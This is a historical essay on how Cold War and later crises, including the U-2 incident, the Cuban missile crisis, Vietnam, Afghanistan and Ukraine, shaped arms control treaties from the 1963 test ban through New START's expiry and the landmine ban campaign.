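By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would suspend voluntarily while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders were to settle the two remaining questions at a summit in Paris that May: how many inspections each country would accept, and how long the voluntary halt would last.

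On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Soviet territory. Khrushchev denounced American spying on the first day of the summit and walked out, according to the Eisenhower Library. The negotiators in Geneva carried on with little hope. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

The summit might have failed even without the U-2 incident. The sides were far apart on inspections, and Eisenhower, in his last year in office, could not bind his successor to a halt in testing. Still, the incident did the talks much more harm than the Cuban crisis did, though it was far less dangerous. One likely reason is that the plane had been spying, which is what Khrushchev accused the inspectors of wanting to do. The incident embarrassed both governments without frightening either into compromise.

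The next crisis, over Berlin, was worse for the talks. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, and on 1 September, at the height of the dispute, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out 31 tests in three months, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, including the largest explosion in history. Within two weeks of the resumption, Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he said. "They had spit in our eye three times." American atmospheric tests resumed in April 1962, and the world's four nuclear powers set off a record 178 nuclear explosions that year.

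The three East-West crises between 1960 and 1962 had mixed effects on agreements. The U-2 incident ruined a summit, and the Berlin crisis helped end a nuclear testing moratorium that had lasted almost three years. Anyone who cites the Cuban missile crisis as proof that crises produce agreements has to explain why the other two hindered them.

### A partial ban on the table

On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties. The first banned all tests and left the number of inspections open. The second banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed them underground.

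Eisenhower had already offered a partial ban covering only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had made a similar offer two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Khrushchev had rejected both, and he rejected this draft too, insisting on a complete ban.

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, because other kinds of tests could be detected from a distance. An explosion in the open air sends out sound waves and scatters radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far from the site. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost as soon as it happened. Each side could therefore monitor a partial ban from outside the other's borders, and signing it exposed no additional secrets.

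### Three inspections or seven

For a few weeks after the missile crisis, it looked as though fear might produce the complete ban after all. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle, a year after the Soviet government had ruled them out. He offered two or three a year, saying that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Kennedy replied, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already a large cut from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20.

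Talks in New York in January 1963 made no progress. By February the Americans had come down to seven on-site inspections a year, according to a chronology in TIME, while the Soviets stayed at two or three. Kennedy had privately authorised William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), to settle for five. Foster never got to make that offer because the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one".

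A few months after a crisis that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, the two governments were deadlocked over a few site visits a year. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, points out that neither side's number came from a seismologist. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented a deal even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

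Khrushchev's objection to inspections also had little to do with seismology. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union had exaggerated its nuclear strength, and he had even less reason to admit foreigners now that the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been passing the truth to the West.

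Bidgood (2022) argues in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, an essay published in *Foreign Policy* three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that deep mistrust left by the Cuban crisis made progress on nuclear arms control almost impossible for eight months. She overstates this a little, since the December letter shows that Khrushchev did shift his position. But the shift produced no agreement, and by the spring the talks were as badly stuck as they had been before the crisis.

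### Ten days in Moscow

Private letters between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev broke the deadlock, and the three leaders agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an end to Cold War hostility and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Norman Cousins, an editor who had been meeting Khrushchev in secret, supplied some of the speech's language. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and the Soviet government broadcast a full translation.

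In the same month the two governments set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis their messages had taken as long as 11 hours to arrive, Allison writes, at a time when a late reply could have started a war. Officials had discussed such a link before Cuba but made little progress. The hotline is the clearest case of the crisis producing an agreement. It was also the easiest thing to agree on, because it didn't limit weapons or reveal secrets, and the leaders had just seen why they needed it.

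On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev accepted the idea of a partial ban, but he wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc alongside it. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, began talks in Moscow on 15 July. That day Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. When the envoys offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Members of the American delegation had telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have had to advise on underground tests, but nobody answered. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, treat this as a sign that the Soviet side had already given up on a complete ban.

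Most of the remaining argument was about how a country could leave the treaty. The Americans wanted the right to withdraw if another country, mainly China, carried out nuclear explosions. The Soviets would not accept any mention of explosions, and the two sides agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. The non-aggression pact was only mentioned in the final communiqué.

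The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. The agreed text came about nine months after the Cuban crisis and more than nine years after Castle Bravo, so the lag depends heavily on which shock one counts from.

### What the crisis changed

The simplest explanation for the treaty is that the crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev later described the two powers as squared off, "each with its finger on the button", and Kennedy said it was insane that two men could decide to end civilisation. Buchleiter argues in *Crises as Catalysts* that going to the brink of war pushed both of them to reopen the talks, and the letter of December 1962 is good evidence for this. But fear did not change what either side would accept on inspections,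 the issue that had blocked a treaty since 1958. They avoided that issue by signing a treaty that required less of the Soviet Union than Khrushchev had offered in December.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve no more, so fear may not be what moved him. He then needed another way to deal with Germany. Soviet leaders dreaded a West German bomb, and Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, sees their pressure on Berlin as an indirect way of expressing that fear. A country that signed the test ban would find it much harder to build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union came to an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. On this reading, the treaty was partly a settlement of the Berlin dispute, a settlement the United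 States had been unwilling to press on the West Germans before Cuba. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that nobody had consulted him.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which was open by 1963, probably explains the timing better than anything else. Deng Xiaoping led a delegation to Moscow for acrimonious talks in the same month that Harriman was there. A few weeks earlier the British ambassador to Washington had said that the prospects for a test ban depended on how those talks went. On 18 July Harriman cabled home what he called a "logical theory" of Khrushchev's motives. China would refuse to sign, he wrote, so Khrushchev would recruit as many countries as possible to isolate it on an issue that poorer countries cared about. A partial ban suited this purpose because almost any government could sign it without letting in inspectors.

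Harriman was guessing. A CIA briefing at the end of July listed several Soviet motives, including slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and cutting defence spending. Khrushchev also ignored American hints that the two powers might act jointly against the Chinese nuclear programme. But the quarrel with China got much worse between August 1962, when he rejected a partial ban, and July 1963, when he accepted one. It is hard to find anything else, apart from Cuba, that changed as much in that time.

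Kennedy also worried about China and the spread of the bomb. In March 1963 he spoke of a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. These worries predate the crisis, and so does the draft of a partial ban. Buchleiter credits ACDA, which the Kennedy administration had set up in September 1961, with preparing a limited ban that needed no inspectors. Foster described that work to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 1962, a month before the crisis. Buchleiter goes too far in presenting it as a shift in the American position that ended the impasse, because American presidents had been offering something similar since 1959, and it was Khrushchev who changed his mind. The preparation explains why the negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days.

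Bidgood similarly writes that the crisis produced no new ideas about disarmament, and that it is unclear what it would have achieved without existing proposals to pick up.

The crisis may also have helped Kennedy in the Senate. Bidgood's essay reports that George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel at the time, believed it gave Kennedy "the enhanced authority" to get a treaty ratified. Public opinion had certainly shifted. A Gallup poll in July 1961 found Americans in favour of testing by two to one, while the 1963 treaty had wide support. Fallout and years of campaigning also contributed to that change. Even after the crisis, Kennedy faced opposition. In the spring of 1963 conservatives in both parties were attacking his negotiating position as too weak, and the military chiefs insisted that the country needed tests "in all environments" to keep its lead.

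Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by agreeing to their four conditions: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of monitoring other countries' tests.

Without the Cuban crisis, there would still have been a draft treaty, public anger about fallout and a Soviet quarrel with China. Khrushchev might well have accepted a partial ban anyway, though probably later and with a politically weaker president to get it through the Senate.

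### What the treaty left alone

Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the open air, and the fallout from their tests fell sharply, which was what the treaty's supporters among the public most wanted. An official American study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that the fallout of the 1950s caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The treaty did very little to limit weapons. The superpowers kept testing underground for three more decades, and the number of underground tests rose after 1963, according to EBSCO. Some of these explosions leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders, which the treaty forbade. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which neither superpower publicly criticised the other for these leaks. Bidgood reports that between 1962 and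 1968 the American nuclear stockpile grew by almost 16 percent and the Soviet one nearly tripled.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the test ban treaty could increase the country's nuclear lead, since the United States was better at testing underground. In private he assured Adenauer that the United States and West Germany should "continue to expand their forces" under it. The American government also kept its promise to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, maintaining ships, aircraft and laboratories for this purpose until 1993 at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

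China and France refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, gives the treaty some credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. China could develop a bomb without signing, so the treaty must have mostly slowed countries less determined than China.

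Kimball and Boese add that the 1963 treaty had a drawback few people foresaw. Once the mushroom clouds were gone, much of the public pressure for a complete test ban faded. Negotiators did not finish one until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

Some American leaders also took a lesson from Cuba about military strength rather than restraint. In 1983 Ronald Reagan, defending his own military build-up, recalled that the United States had held an eight-to-one nuclear advantage in 1962. "So when we stood up and looked them in the eye, they blinked," he said.

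## Agreements by powers at war: Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine

In the decade after they signed the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons and the first limits on long-range missiles. For most of that decade, American troops were fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming the other side, so an active war does not necessarily make governments refuse all limits. Soviet and Russian wars did far more harm to agreements.

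### Treaties signed during the Vietnam War

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 1 July 1968, when more than 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb by the start of 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, but Cameron notes that they do not promise to complete it.

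Both superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons. China's first test had shown that a country the CIA thought barely able to feed itself could build them. An American government committee worried that India and Egypt would follow, and then West Germany. The Soviet Union still worried most about West Germany, especially because the United States was planning a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany.

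According to Cameron, the two governments settled this in the second half of 1966, after further signs that India was moving towards a bomb. The Americans quietly gave up on the fleet. The Soviets accepted that West Germany would sit on a NATO committee for nuclear planning, and stopped asking for wording that would have ended the training of allied crews to deliver American bombs. American aircraft were attacking North Vietnam throughout, but the treaty took nothing away from the American war effort because it mainly limited what other countries could have.

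The Biological Weapons Convention limited its signatories' own arsenals. President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, on advice that they were slow and unpredictable and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons in one treaty, which would have brought the tear gas and herbicides Americans were using in Vietnam into the talks. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and the superpowers and Britain signed the convention on 10 April 1972.

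The convention bans making and keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union later secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, as President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992. Because the United States gave up weapons it did not want and the Soviet Union kept its own, the deal is poor evidence that a country at war will accept a real sacrifice.

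The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are a harder test. They began in November 1969 and ended with two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The idea was that a government unable to shield its cities from retaliation would not dare strike first. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. This left the Americans with 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviets with about 1,600.

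The Vietnam War probably made the American government keener on the ABM Treaty. By 1969 Congress had tired of military spending, and that August a proposal to stop the American anti-missile system failed only because the vice president, Spiro Agnew, broke a tie in the Senate. Nixon's negotiators were offering to limit a system that Congress might soon have refused to pay for.

### Why Moscow did not cancel the 1972 summit

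The Moscow meeting nearly didn't happen. North Vietnam had invaded the South on 30 March 1972 with Soviet-made tanks and artillery. In April American bombers raided Haiphong, the port through which most Soviet supplies arrived, and damaged Soviet merchant ships. On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that the navy was mining the harbour. Foreign ships had three days to leave.

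Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought the Soviets might well call off the summit, and Nixon considered cancelling it first to avoid the humiliation. Brezhnev had stronger grounds to cancel than Khrushchev had when he walked out of the 1960 Paris summit over one spy plane, but he went ahead with the meeting.

Germany was much of the reason Moscow kept the summit. The West German parliament was about to vote on treaties that accepted the borders drawn after the Second World War, which Moscow had wanted for a generation. The government in Bonn had almost no majority, and a Soviet quarrel with Washington could have led to the treaties' defeat. Parliament approved them on 17 May, five days before Nixon landed. The Soviets were also concerned about China. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and cancelling the summit would have left the Chinese on better terms with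 Washington than Moscow was. The Soviets also wanted American grain, and in July the American and Soviet governments agreed on $750 million of credit to buy it.

The arms agreements also mattered because they recognised the Soviet Union as the equal of the United States and restricted anti-missile technology, in which the Americans were ahead. Cancelling would have given up both benefits without reopening Haiphong, and supplies could still reach North Vietnam by rail through China.

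Brezhnev had also staked his position on better relations with the West. Petro Shelest, the party leader in Ukraine, opposed receiving Nixon and lost his post that month.

On 24 May Brezhnev and two other Soviet leaders took Nixon to a country house outside Moscow and berated him about Vietnam for three hours. They then had a cheerful dinner together, and Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, resumed negotiating over missiles that night. North Vietnam's leaders regarded Nixon's visit as a betrayal.

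The summit shows that a government can sign an arms agreement with an enemy's main supplier, but it is less clear how often this will happen. Brezhnev had several reasons to go ahead in May 1972 that he would not have had a few years earlier, most of them unrelated to missiles.

### Rain as a weapon

The Vietnam War also led to a treaty about a technology that was new to warfare. In October 1966 American aircraft dropped canisters of silver iodide and lead iodide into clouds over southern Laos, without telling the Laotian government. Water droplets high in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing point. They freeze onto particles of these chemicals, which releases heat that can make the cloud grow and drop more rain. The Defense Department reported that 82 percent of the clouds rained soon after seeding and called the trial a great success, although clouds there often rain without seeding.

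From March 1967 the Air Force flew these missions every rainy season from a base in Thailand. The programme went through several code names, the best known being Popeye. It was meant to lengthen the monsoon over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Officers hoped extra rain would soften the roads, start landslides and wash out river crossings. By July 1972 crews had flown 2,602 missions and dropped more than 47,000 canisters.

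The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson reported the secret cloud-seeding programme in March 1971, to little effect. In spring 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. On 3 July 1972 Seymour Hersh described the programme at length in the *New York Times*. One official asked him, "What's worse, dropping bombs or rain?" Defenders of gas weapons had made much the same argument in the 1920s. The Air Force flew its last seeding mission two days after the article appeared. In January 1974 Laird admitted that his testimony had been wrong.

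Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island had been pressing the Pentagon about the rumours since 1971 and had already proposed a treaty against using the environment as a weapon. In July 1973 the Senate passed his resolution by 82 votes to 10. The resolution did not bind the president, and the Defense Department was reluctant to give up the option. In March 1974 officials briefed Pell in secret, and he published the transcript two months later. They told him seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas, but they could not show how much it had slowed the enemy's trucks.

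Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in July 1974 to discuss a ban on environmental warfare. On 21 August 1975, four months after the Vietnam War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in Geneva. The UN General Assembly endorsed the final text in December 1976, and states began signing the Environmental Modification Convention, known as ENMOD, on 18 May 1977.

Members promise not to make hostile use of techniques that change the environment if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and cause destruction, damage or injury to another member. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant lasting for months or roughly a season, and "severe" meant involving serious harm to people, natural resources or property. The effects need to meet only one of these definitions. The negotiators' examples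 included artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody knew how to make.

The Americans wanted this threshold. Mexico and Argentina objected that it seemed to permit anything smaller. ENMOD might not have covered Popeye. The seeding went on over a wide area for whole seasons, which suggests that it would have, but a lawyer could argue that muddy roads are not "destruction, damage or injury". The convention also leaves states free to develop the technology.

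Hersh's article is a good example of a shock, since the programme stopped at once and agreed drafts followed in about three years. But the United States did not negotiate while it was seeding clouds, and by the time it did negotiate, its own officials could not say the method had worked.

### Prague and Kabul

Soviet invasions twice stopped agreements that were nearly ready. On the evening of 20 August 1968, President Johnson was preparing to announce that he would visit the Soviet Union and that talks on strategic weapons would open at the end of September. The Soviet ambassador then came to the White House to tell him that troops were entering Czechoslovakia, whose government had been loosening communist rule. Johnson dropped the announcement, and the Senate put off its vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until the following March.

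The invasion of Czechoslovakia interrupted the talks when the Vietnam War had not, although it involved too little fighting to count as an active war. Johnson was trying to revive the summit within months, and on the day Nixon took office in January 1969 the Soviet government said it was ready to talk. Nixon held back, partly because he hoped to trade the talks for Soviet help over Vietnam. SALT opened on 17 November 1969, more than a year late, and Nixon's caution caused most of the delay.

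The delay made it harder to limit missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. The United States had first flight-tested these missiles four days before the invasion, and had begun deploying them by the time SALT I froze the number of launchers. The agreement left both sides free to add warheads. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had neglected such technology while they argued over numbers, as Cameron recounts. An earlier start might not have produced a ban, since the Pentagon wanted the missiles badly, but stopping them would have been easier before the tests than after.

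The second interruption came with SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, and capped how many could carry multiple warheads. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

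Even without the invasion, Carter may not have had the 67 Senate votes he needed for the treaty. The foreign relations committee had approved it by only 9 votes to 6, and many senators thought it left the Soviet Union with too many heavy missiles. It had also lost support in the autumn after an alarm over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which had been there for years.

Both governments then followed most of the treaty's limits for years. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviets showed the same restraint. The US Navy later scrapped a missile submarine to stay within the treaty's limits. American military chiefs feared that without the ceilings the Soviets, who were still producing missiles, could expand faster than the United States. The Soviet Union kept to most of the limits, but it never made the cuts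 of about 250 launchers that the treaty would have required, and Washington accused it of several violations. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan gave up the policy in 1986, and that November the United States went over the ceiling.

Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan then, and also a year later, when Reagan signed the INF Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The war did not prevent that agreement, although the invasion had kept the Senate from ratifying an earlier treaty.

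### New START and the invasion of Ukraine

New START stayed in force through Russia's first war against Ukraine. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries kept inspecting each other's bases after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it permitted.

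Other agreements were collapsing well before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, lists several in a 2021 paper for CSBA, an American defence think tank. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. It then developed a missile that broke the INF Treaty, so the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019. Edelman also blames China's growing arsenal, which a treaty between the United States and Russia could not limit.

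New START had the most thorough checks of any treaty still in force. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*, lists them. Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year and received data on the other's forces every six months. Each had to notify the other when it moved weapons and was not allowed to hide them from satellites. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

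New START inspections had stopped in March 2020 by mutual agreement because of COVID-19. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off a separate dialogue on nuclear stability, but the two governments kept discussing how to restart inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. On 8 August the United States gave notice of an inspection, and within a day Russia closed all its sites to inspectors. Russia said Western visa and travel restrictions were stopping its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department replied that nothing prevented them from coming.

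In the same month, a conference of NPT members considered a final document in which Russia and the United States would promise to seek a successor to New START before 2026. Both countries were ready to accept that promise, but Russia blocked the whole document over a reference to Ukraine.

In November, shortly before the treaty's commission was due to meet about the inspections, Russian officials called off the meeting. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that they refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions on Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach of the treaty, and on 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

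In his speech, Putin objected to inspections because of the war. Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russia's strategic bombers, in December. He said that Western specialists had helped to prepare such attacks and that the same countries now wanted to inspect Russian bases. New START inspectors did not choose targets for Ukraine, and satellites showed the bombers clearly enough. Still, Putin's objection reflects the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the war had made that fear much easier to believe.

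Russia kept part of the treaty, and its foreign ministry promised to observe the limits on numbers and continue giving notice of missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated in stages, first withholding its own data and then, in June, its daily notifications. That month it also offered talks without preconditions. By late November there was no sign that Moscow was ready for them, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, a paper by American, Russian and German experts.

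### Expiry and what followed

By 2025 the two sides had switched positions, and Russia was asking to keep limits. On 22 September Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He wanted a better agreement that included more countries.

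New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said the treaty did not cover Russia's much larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons or China's build-up. He did not cite the war in Ukraine as a reason for letting the limits lapse. China refused to join any talks until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts. American and Russian envoys reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi, but no agreement was made public. On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the old ceilings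 only as long as the United States did.

Neither government has announced that it has exceeded the limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load some from its reserves (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster). A month earlier Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, had said that full talks would require a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026, *Рябков*).

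On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Russia was then at war in Ukraine, and the United States was at war with Iran, where the fighting had settled into rival blockades. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and that Xi's remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two cut their arsenals first. That omission may matter if the dialogue ever starts.

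The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, according to Croucher's scathing *Newsweek* commentary, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Croucher points out that the statement from the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit named Afghanistan and two other wars, while the Shenzhen declaration named none. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes Putin saying the talks had helped the three to "better understand one another". The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for formal talks on nuclear arms, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

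### Why some agreements survived

Washington and Moscow were on opposite sides in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, so that alone does not explain why some agreements survived and others did not. Soviet-made missiles were shooting down American pilots during the SALT talks, and the United States was sending Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan guerrillas while it negotiated the INF Treaty. In the Ukraine war, however, Western-armed forces have attacked weapons covered by New START on Russian soil, which did not happen to American or Soviet strategic forces in the earlier wars. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed a number of strategic bombers at several Russian bases.

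The government fighting the war was usually not the one that broke off the talks. Johnson and Nixon pursued agreements throughout Vietnam, and Brezhnev wanted SALT to go ahead after Czechoslovakia and SALT II after Afghanistan. The United States halted the talks in 1968, shelved SALT II in 1980 and ended the stability dialogue in 2022, each time to punish an invasion. Russia's refusal of inspections is the exception. The overall pattern weakens the claim that a government at war will not accept limits, at least on weapons it isn't using. No one was firing intercontinental missiles in Vietnam. The United States did use cloud seeding and herbicides there, and it accepted limits on them only after it had stopped.

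American domestic politics explains much of this pattern. A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and few senators will vote for one with a country that has just invaded its neighbour. Brezhnev had to persuade only a few colleagues in private, and could remove Shelest. But the Senate sometimes encouraged agreements. Senators' weariness with Vietnam gave Nixon a reason to trade away anti-missile defences, and their anger over rainmaking pushed a reluctant administration towards ENMOD.

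Satellites helped the limits of the 1970s last because SALT limited things large enough to count from orbit, such as missile silos and submarines. By Edelman's account, the agreements of that period became possible when negotiators stopped insisting on on-site inspections. New START also limited warheads, and inspectors could check how many were under a missile's nose cone, but satellites could not. Without inspections, American confidence declined, and a State Department report covering 2024 judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year.

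The wishes of the two governments mattered more than any of this. In the 1980s Reagan kept to a treaty he disliked because he expected to do worse without it. In 2026 the American government expected to do better without New START, mainly because of China, and let the limits lapse although Russia had offered to keep them. The war in Ukraine did not cause that decision, but it took up the four years in which the two countries could have negotiated a replacement. In August 2022 both had been prepared to promise to do so.

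## Landmines and cluster munitions: the bans and the withdrawals

Armies were laying anti-personnel mines every day when the campaign to ban them began, whereas nobody used intercontinental missiles in war while the superpowers negotiated over them. An anti-personnel mine is a small charge that explodes when someone steps on it or walks into a tripwire. In the 1990s, one could cost as little as $3 to make and several hundred dollars to find and remove, and it could stay dangerous for decades after the soldiers who laid it had left.

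### Harm that outlasted the wars

Much of the evidence about mines came from doctors, deminers and aid workers who reached villages after the fighting had stopped or died down. In 1991 Physicians for Human Rights and a branch of Human Rights Watch estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb to a mine. Estimates for Angola reached 70,000 amputees, though nobody had surveyed the whole country.

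Neil Andersson and two colleagues published a more systematic study in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995. They surveyed nearly 33,000 households in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. Six percent of households reported a mine victim, and about a third of the victims died in the blast. Most victims were farming or herding at the time, except in Bosnia, where more than half the accidents happened during military activity, usually patrols. The researchers estimated that without mines, farm output could more than double in the Cambodian communities but would rise by only about 4 percent in the Mozambican ones.

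The campaign's best-known number was much less reliable. Governments and charities commonly said that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee repeated the figure in 1997. In 1998 the US State Department cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Some fitted artificial limbs or cleared mines, and one, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, represented former soldiers and employed the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams. Cambodia's factions had signed a peace agreement a year earlier, and Mozambique's signed one that month. The Bosnian war ended in 1995, before serious negotiations on a ban had started. Outsiders could count the victims largely because the fighting had stopped. No single atrocity produced the mine ban, so there is no clear lag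 between an atrocity and the treaty.

### The 1996 protocol

The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines did not cover civil wars, in which armies and rebels were laying many of the mines. Members met in Vienna in September 1995 to revise it, failed to agree, and finished the revision in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

The revised protocol covers civil wars and requires every anti-personnel mine to contain enough metal for a detector to find. A mine outside a fenced and guarded area must destroy itself within 30 days, and if that fails, a backup must deactivate it within 120 days. Armies may still use mines that meet these conditions, and governments could put off the new technical requirements for nine years.

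The revision disappointed the roughly 40 governments that already wanted a complete ban. Campaigners pointed out that rich armies would buy self-destructing mines while poor ones would keep using the cheap kind. The consensus rule had helped the governments that most wanted to keep their mines, including China and Russia, hold out for the long delay.

The protocol has one advantage over the better-known mine ban treaty, which is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted it. None of them has joined the ban, so the protocol is still the main treaty limit on mines for those five countries.

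### Fourteen months to a treaty

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited 50 states and 24 observers to a strategy meeting in Ottawa. At the end he asked governments to come back in 14 months and sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). No text had been agreed, he had not cleared the request with most of the governments in the room, and some of their diplomats were furious.

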